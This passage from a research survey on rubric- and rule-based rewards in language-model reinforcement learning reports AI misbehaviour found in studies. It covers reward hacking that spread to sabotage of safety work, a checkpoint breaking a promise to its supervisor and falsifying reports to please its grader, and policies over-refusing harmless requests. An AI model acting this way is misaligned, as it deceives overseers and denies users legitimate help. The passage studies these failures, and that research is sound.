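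The criterion against false claims would need a weight above 3 for this change to lower the score. Even then, it would penalize only the first false claim, because a response can't fail the same criterion twice. With the original weights, the policy could add three more false claims that met the last three presence criteria. The response would then contain four false claims and score 10/11.

The training results fit this explanation. The share of presence criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can satisfy. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared responses to the same prompt at different points in training. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false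 claims (0.20). They did not have a higher proportion of false claims, so the policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance the criteria and retrain, so their evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. The way a reward combines verdicts may also contribute. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing only how verdicts were combined recovered part of the quality lost in training.

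### Why errors about the best responses matter most

No developer can write down every missing rule, so it helps to know which ones to look for first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue for rules that distinguish excellent responses from merely good ones. Their argument starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the usual KL penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

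The reward is in the exponent, so training concentrates on the responses with the highest scores. If the starting model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores and fewer than 1% from the bottom half.

Let $f$ be the function that turns a response's true reward into its proxy score. The trained policy's average true reward is then

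$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u) \, e^{u/\beta} \, du}{\beta \left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of a response whose proxy score is $u$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a perfect proxy gives an average true reward of 0.90. A proxy that reverses the order of the worst half of responses gives 0.898, and one that reverses the best half gives 0.60. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking the best 40% of responses correctly is enough for a nearly optimal result, however the rest are ranked.

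The theorem makes several strong assumptions: the starting model's true rewards are uniformly distributed, the proxy only rearranges them, and training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always score the same. A rubric that gives extra credit for length breaks that assumption. The theorem is therefore a good reason to check a rubric on strong responses, but it doesn't describe how a policy learns to exploit a missing rule.

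To find rules for strong responses, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then improve it using responses from other models. In each round, the current rubric scored the candidate responses, and GPT-4.1 looked for what separated the top two. In one medical case, two strong answers tied, but only one said the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added that as a criterion.

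They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with different versions of the rubrics and measured the trained models' win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

| Rubrics | Win rate (%) | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5 | 31.6 |
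| Refined with four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4 | 35.1 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores are the more independent measure. In longer runs, performance with the original rubrics peaked early and fell quickly. Performance with the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

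Even refined rubrics had trouble ranking strong responses. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best refined version agreed 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. But a tie gives the policy nothing to learn from, and ties are likely when both responses meet nearly every criterion.

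### Adding criteria during training

Zhang and colleagues finish their rubrics before training, when nobody has seen what the policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, the current policy and a comparison model each write eight responses to a prompt. The comparison model is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model compares the responses in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight of these criteria to the human-written rubric and scores the policy's responses on the full list.

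Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would move the weights if the reward included every relevant criterion, and $g_R$ the direction when it includes only the listed ones. Then

$$\| g_U - g_R \| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\| \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \|^2\right]} \; \| w_I \|_1$$

where $\| w_I \|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, which they call implicit. Listing a missing criterion lowers this maximum error. The bound assumes, however, that each new criterion really belongs in the reward and has the right weight.

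An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how adding a criterion to a rubric can fail. A prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the response mention limewater turning milky. Two responses do so and get full marks. One adds an irrelevant detail about solubility, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues treat the second addition as desirable and missing from the rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that addition would reward a false claim.

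In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the added criteria improved on human-written rubrics alone. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% to 55.0% when the comparison model was the policy from the previous step. With a correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain much of the gain. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, where a judge can't favor longer answers, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Taking new criteria from single responses instead of pairs gave 48.1% on AlpacaEval and 33.6% on GPQA-Diamond, which supports comparing responses.

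The new criteria can also repeat the old imbalance. For a prompt about an economical chemical synthesis, the system added 13 criteria. One required the response to be concise, while about half required more content, such as purification steps, a cost analysis and advice on scaling up. The language model was instructed to look for reward hacking, but also to base every criterion on one of the two responses, so it may miss a fault that both responses share or a fact that both leave out.

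### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does without a fixed list. A second model, called the critic, reads each response and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that a program handles badly. An external validator then checks that point. If it finds a fault, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on the results, so the critic keeps adapting as the policy improves.

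The method relies on a simple identity. If every verdict $s$ is 0 or 1, then

$$\prod_{c} s(c, x, y) = \min_{c} \, s(c, x, y)$$

A response meets every possible criterion if and only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would always find that criterion, so checking it alone could replace checking an endless list. In the 11-criterion example, a critic that identified the false claim would reduce the reward to 0, however many presence criteria the response met.

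Wu and colleagues first tested RLAC on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, checking the facts against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800 for RLAC. On code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average benchmark score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a policy trained on a fixed set of tests.

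In two further experiments, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, wrote biographies. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. When they stopped training the critic, the share reached 82.5%, slightly above the full method's 81.7%. But the policy achieved this by including less information. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the full method. A reward based only on finding errors can favour leaving things out, which is the reverse of the problem with presence criteria.

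RLAC can enforce rules that nobody wrote down, but only where a reliable check exists. A validator can look up a date of birth on Wikipedia or run a program to expose a bug. No comparable check exists for whether medical advice buries its most urgent point, so the validator would have to be another language model, with a grader's usual weaknesses.

### Leaving out criteria at random

OnlineRubrics and RLAC add new rules. *Rubric Dropout* proposes a method that needs fewer resources, keeping the rubric as written but making it harder to exploit. At each training step, the system ignores a random share of the criteria, usually 30–50%, and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion.

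The effect is easiest to see before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Let $u_i$ be the response's weighted lead over its group on the full rubric, and $\tilde{u}_i$ its lead on the criteria that remain. If the system drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde{u}_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With $f$ at 0.5, both have an average lead of 2. The standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the policy gets a noisier signal from the response that depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method might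 work, and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

The same formula shows why dropout can't supply a missing rule. In the 11-criterion example, adding the three claims makes the response meet three more criteria and fail one it had met. Randomly dropping half the criteria halves the average net gain from 2 to 1, but adding the claims still raises the average score. If the rubric had no criterion against false claims, no random selection from it would contain one.

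The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and evaluated them on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its score from the training grader kept rising to 72%. Late in training, averaged over steps 400 to 600, the medical score from the stronger judge was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria dropped. The corresponding science scores were 50.4% and 57.4%. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the medical score was 27.7%, slightly worse than without dropout.

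Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The best medical scores with and without it were almost equal. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who stopped training at the peak would therefore gain much less from dropout.

The smaller gains may also be due to chance. With 50% dropout, the 4-billion-parameter model's reported score in medicine rose from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1%. Most other settings had only one run. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but the stronger judge also worked from rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether the answers improved in ways that no rubric covers.

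Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them are similar. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing and the system independently drops each half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. This raised late-training scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. But the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weak repeat run of ordinary dropout, and the grouped version would have scored lower than the first run.

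### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for missing rules in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with two stages. In the first, a language model writes a response that is meant to pass every criterion and still fail the task. The grader confirms that the response gets full marks, and the same language model, now judging without seeing the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. In the second stage, that model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the faulty response loses marks and a final review, also by that model, finds that the other valid criteria have survived. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops after three in a row without an accepted change.

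In one example, a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks where the response places Paris. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 after repair, so most repairs must have rewritten or replaced criteria.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses with known preferences. The repaired rubrics favoured the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. When the attacking model described possible faults without writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%. A concrete response evidently helps because the other models can check whether its fault is real.

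Training with the repaired rubrics also produced the best policies in 13 of 15 cases, across three small models and five measures. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for the original rubrics and 31.9% for *Chasing the Tail*. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not track the training reward against an independent measure of quality, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues detected the problem.

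The loop also misses some exploits, because an attack counts only if it earns full marks. In the 11-criterion example, a response with a false claim always fails one criterion, so the loop would find no flaw in how the rubric handles false claims. Yet the policy could still raise its score from 5/11 to 7/11 by adding three claims, one of them false. The method can add a missing rule, but it isn't designed to detect when an existing rule has too little weight.

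Its success also depends on the attacking model finding the faults that the policy will later exploit. OnlineRubrics works from the policy's actual responses, but it can react only after a fault has appeared. The two methods could be combined, with repairs before training and new criteria during it, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

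## Effects on behaviour the rules did not cover

A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding it in only one kind of conversation can also change its behaviour in conversations the rules don't cover.

### A reward for playful writing

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 started using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. In November 2025, after the model's release, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal habits. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.

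The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and most of it came from the "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose that instructed the model to be playful and not to take itself too seriously. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

The instructions explained part of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

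That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was. It also doesn't show that the words themselves raised the reward. An output that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have raised the reward instead. Training would have a similar effect either way, because an update makes the whole response more likely, including any word that tends to accompany the rewarded style.

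OpenAI does not say whether this reward came from a grader applying written rules or from a model trained on preferences. If it was a grader, the bias towards goblins was an implicit rule the grader added when interpreting a word such as "playful". If it was a preference reward model, the bias came from the comparisons in its training data. The case is therefore evidence about rewards in general, and can't show that rule-based rewards are especially prone to this problem.

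The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without it, and by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let $p$ be the probability that a response mentions a goblin, and let $n$ be 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it:

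$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,n$$

Training with the prompt can raise $b$, which affects only Nerdy responses, or $a$, which affects all responses. Raising $a$ by 1.1 triples the odds of a goblin both with and without the prompt. A real network doesn't store the habit in two separate numbers, but the data look like the result of a change mostly in $a$.

OpenAI concludes that the evidence suggests transfer from the Nerdy training. However, something else in the training data could have raised both rates, and OpenAI does not describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a stronger test.

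### How reused outputs spread a habit

Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for a model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop. In its example, the reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins. The policy then mentions goblins more often, so more of the fine-tuning examples contain them. A model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily even before its own reinforcement learning begins. Because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy sometimes produces, any reward that favours the habit can then strengthen it more easily.

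A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar verbal habits, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The loop makes a faulty reward harder to correct. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. But retiring the personality removed only the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data to change what later models learned.

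GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not in use. The reused outputs, the reward or both could have caused the increase. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool.

A developer who fixes a reward may therefore also need to look for its effects in stored outputs. These are easy to find when the habit is an unusual word, but would be much harder to find for a habit such as sounding too certain, which no word search could reliably detect.

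### From gaming coding rewards to other misbehaviour

Mentioning goblins does little harm, but more serious behaviour might spread in the same way. One form of this spread is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow kind of misbehaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examines whether reward hacking can cause it.

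*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, summarises an experiment in which an Anthropic team gave models factual knowledge about reward hacking during pretraining, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with rewards they could game. In coding, a reward based on tests can give full marks to work that doesn't do what the developer wanted. The models reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

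The timing suggests that the two changes are connected, but it can't show that one caused the other. In a more informative test, MacDiarmid and colleagues changed how the training prompts described the gaming, using a method called inoculation prompting. The prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, so a model that games the reward is following its instructions. This reduced the broader misalignment, which suggests that the side effects of gaming a reward depend partly on how the prompt describes it.

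Jagadeesh and colleagues discuss one explanation, which is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character and training selects among them. A response that games the reward fits a dishonest character if the instructions forbid gaming, and reinforcing it then makes other dishonest behaviour more likely, but the same response fits a cooperative character if the instructions permit gaming. On this account, the side effects of a flawed rule depend partly on whether the model has reason to see the rewarded behaviour as forbidden.

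In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the remedy as partial and say it can still leave undesirable generalisation. They cite Dubiński and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which argues that common interventions can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. The new wording also doesn't fix the reward, which still reinforces work that the developer didn't want.

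In a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for the effect outside a company's own training environments and found weaker evidence. Misalignment rates were low on every test except Frame Colleague. A reader pointed out that a prompt asking the model to game the task had produced the highest average misalignment rate, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's finding. Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions about prompt wording.

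The Anthropic experiment therefore shows that gaming a reward can lead to broader misalignment, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Giving the model information about reward hacking in advance probably made the gaming easier to learn. The effect of prompt wording is also less certain than the original result suggests, because the follow-up didn't clearly reproduce it.

### Whether training makes models side with their grader

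In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest another way that small shortcuts could lead to broader misbehaviour. A model that repeatedly benefits from shortcuts may learn to distinguish the evaluator from the task, and then aim to satisfy the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

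Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Researchers could describe a conflict between the two in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what different parties preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences. In one version, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other version swaps these preferences. They trained a separate copy of the model on each version, with about 4,600 documents for each party.

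In a simpler test, a model that learns only that its grader likes single quotation marks might reasonably infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. Documents that describe a second party with the opposite preference rule out this explanation.

Let $q_1$ be how often the model's code has a certain feature when the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative, and let $q_2$ be how often it has that feature when the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

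$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

If the model uses single quotation marks in 80% of responses when the grader prefers them and in 40% when the leadership does, $\Delta$ is $1.39 + 0.41$, or about 1.8. A positive value means the model follows the grader more than the other party, and zero means swapping their preferences makes no difference.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three matters of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Gaps in pairs that didn't include the grader changed little, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to anything they had read. The increase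 was clear on some tasks, but the evidence was mixed on others.

In the next test, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding assignment.

| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint broke its promise (%) | Late checkpoint broke its promise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40 | 87 |
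| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24 | 9 |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so that figure doesn't mean the documents made it dishonest. Almost all of the difference came from the other version, in which believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the checkpoint from breaking its promise. The checkpoint could act honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

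Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat the tests. On one style choice in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. None of the documents mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so the models had learned something more general than those methods.

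To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party and tested whether the measure identified that party. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training. They also acknowledge that the main result comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

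In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable rewards, but did not find the effect. The effect may be absent in Olmo, or the test may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could be due to a poor set-up.

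### Why training might favour general strategies

Other research tries to predict when such traits will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers report verifying it empirically across several training pipelines and models.

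A much simpler model illustrates the basic idea. Let $p_0$ be the share of responses that show a trait before training, $A$ the average reward advantage of those responses over the rest, and $t$ the amount of training. If $A$ stays constant, the share $p_t$ after training satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + A\,t$$

A trait that starts in 1% of responses reaches 7% when $At$ is 2, 36% when it is 4, and 80% when it is 6. A small, steady advantage can therefore make a trait common after a long period in which it looks negligible.

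An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why it might, suppose that a policy can succeed either with a trick that works in one environment or by working out what the grader wants, which works in all of them. At first the trick is 50 times as common. If a fixed amount of training covers $N$ environments equally, updates reinforce the trick in only one of them. Compared with the trick, the general strategy then becomes more common by a factor of

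$$e^{At(1 - 1/N)}$$

With $At$ equal to 5 and only one environment, the trick stays 50 times as common as the general strategy. With two environments, it is about four times as common. With ten, the general strategy is 1.8 times as common as the trick. These figures assume that both earn the same reward where they work, and that what the policy learns about the grader in one environment carries over fully to the others.

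In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare beforehand, as long as the training is varied enough. If this prediction holds, training on more kinds of task, a common remedy for reward hacking, could remove many narrow tricks but also encourage a model to pursue the grader's approval in general.

The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints from one run without varying the range of environments. A direct test would train copies of a model with the same amount of compute on different numbers of environments, then measure how strongly each copy responds to beliefs about its grader.

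### Rewards for beneficial traits

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by replacing 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to reward beneficial traits. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

A language model generated the conversations from descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 subject areas. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one, a user planning an article about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial the model cited earlier is real. The criteria require the model to retract the claim, avoid invented citations and offer only claims the user can check.

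The researchers compared the two models on 53 other evaluations covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The model with the new data did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three regressions were statistically significant.

The rewards, rather than the conversations, seem to have caused these gains. With the rewards for beneficial traits, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

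Another version received new data only about health. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 and the baseline scored 0.136. Criteria written for medical conversations had improved the model's behaviour on code, so an incomplete rubric can have good effects outside its subject as well as bad ones.

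The training also made the model more cautious. It refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Some of the extra refusals in the evaluations were probably appropriate, because many of those tests involve harmful requests, but the increase in everyday conversations is harder to justify. In cases where both models answered, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain the whole improvement.

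The model was also less affected by prompts that told it to behave badly. Across five health evaluations, a prompt encouraging bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the new model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. The new model was also more resistant to later training on harmful advice than a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, but ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some of that resistance.

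Reward-seeking could explain part of the improvement. A model may have learned that graders now reward honesty, and may behave well wherever it expects to be graded. Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran 16 evaluations based on real user data, which look less like tests. The model did better than the baseline on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the improvement is limited to artificial tests, though it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Training copies of the model on opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, would be a more direct check.

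An outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), had mixed results. OpenAI had not released the details of its data and environments, so Samyani and Jozdien generated their own synthetic conversations and used open-source training environments. On GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved beneficial traits in subjects it had not covered, raised scores on alignment benchmarks and made the model more robust to adversarial prompts. The results were much weaker on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room for improvement.

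## Comparison with reward models trained on human preferences

Preference reward models also give high scores to some bad responses, and policies learn to exploit those errors too. The failures of rule-based rewards therefore matter mainly relative to those of preference models. Only a few experiments have trained the same policy with both kinds of reward, and the results depend on the task and on the grader that applies the rules.

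### OpenAI's trial against human safety labels

Mu and colleagues developed Rule Based Rewards, which score safety using a grader's answers to yes-or-no questions. For comparison, they also trained one policy on human safety labels and another on helpfulness data alone. To produce the safety labels, annotators who had spent several months on similar work sampled four responses to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal of a harmful request earned 7, and forbidden content earned 1. These ratings made up about 1% of the data for the preference reward model, and the rest concerned helpfulness.

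Members of the research team then judged responses from all three policies without knowing which policy had written them. The margins are standard errors.

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 ± 0.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 ± 1.3 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |

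The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which weights them equally, though a developer might not. Compared with training on human labels, training with the rules lowered safety by 2.7 points and reduced over-refusal of harmless requests by 12.3 points. Anyone who considers a point of safety worth more than about 4.5 points of over-refusal should prefer the policy trained on human labels.

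The policy trained with the rules scored only 1.3 points higher than the policy with no safety training, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the combined score probably understates how much safer the rules made the policy. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal, and the size of the standard errors suggests that the safety percentage covers responses to all the prompts. If so, the many harmless requests raised every policy's safety score.

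In a larger test on 790 harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, training with rules made responses safer, but training with human labels improved safety more. Based on the propositions used in training, 69.3% of responses were safe with no safety training, 96.0% with rules and 99.8% with human labels. These figures could share errors with the reward, but Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, produced the same ranking, classifying 85.7%, 95.2% and 98.8% of responses as safe.

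Training on human labels also produced better refusal style. In the medium-sized policies, 93.8% of hard refusals had the ideal style with human labels, compared with 76.7% with rules. All three large policies did about equally well on general benchmarks, so neither kind of safety training obviously reduced ability.

The rules needed much less human labelling. Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the number they had labelled to tune the grader's questions, and trained another medium-sized policy on it. This policy was about as safe as the one trained with rules (94.9% against 94.5%) but answered fewer harmless requests (71.5% against 93.7%). The paper's table of raw results appears to have its safety and over-refusal headings swapped, and these figures correct for that. Different people labelled the two sets, and the rules also drew on thousands of synthetic responses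 and a large grader, so the comparison matches only the number of human labels.

### How a rule disappeared from the labels

The human-label policies in these results were a second attempt. The first policy got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation.

Annotators ranked responses to harmless requests, but only a third of those requests had a low-ranked refusal among their responses. Across the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The researchers had asked for varied responses without specifying how often the responses to a harmless request should include a refusal.

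A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns only from the comparisons in its data. If none of the responses to a harmless prompt is a refusal, nothing in that prompt's data lowers the score of refusing, and the model has to generalise from other prompts, including harmful ones where refusals win. In the extreme case, for a model that could not tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, refusals would win three comparisons for each one they lost. The best fit would then score refusals about 1.1 points higher than other responses, the gap that corresponds to a 75% preference.

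The real reward model did better than that, but it still scored refusals of harmless requests almost the same as helpful answers. Safety labels made up only 1% of its training data, yet the imbalance was enough to ruin the policy.

To repair the data, the researchers took a list of about 50 refusals and used one to replace one of the worse responses to each harmless prompt. They then retrained the reward model and the policy. The large policy still refused about 15% of harmless requests.

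The reward did not match the annotators' instructions, and nobody noticed until training had finished. Mu and colleagues argue that direct rules avoid this problem because the grader penalises the policy whenever it refuses a harmless prompt. This advantage depends on applying the rules directly. Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but it uses them to label comparisons for a reward model, so a gap in those comparisons could leave a principle out of the reward in the same way.

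### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) makes a broader comparison. For each of 130,000 real user instructions, a language model examined several responses of varying quality and wrote a weighted checklist of the ways a response could fail. For the prompt "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist covers whether the text contains the word and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence.

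For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter grader scored two responses on every item. If a program could check an item exactly, the system averaged the program's result with the grader's score. It then labelled the response with the higher weighted average as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

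The comparison used two published preference reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), to label pairs in the same way. It also included the 72-billion-parameter grader without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Grader alone | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
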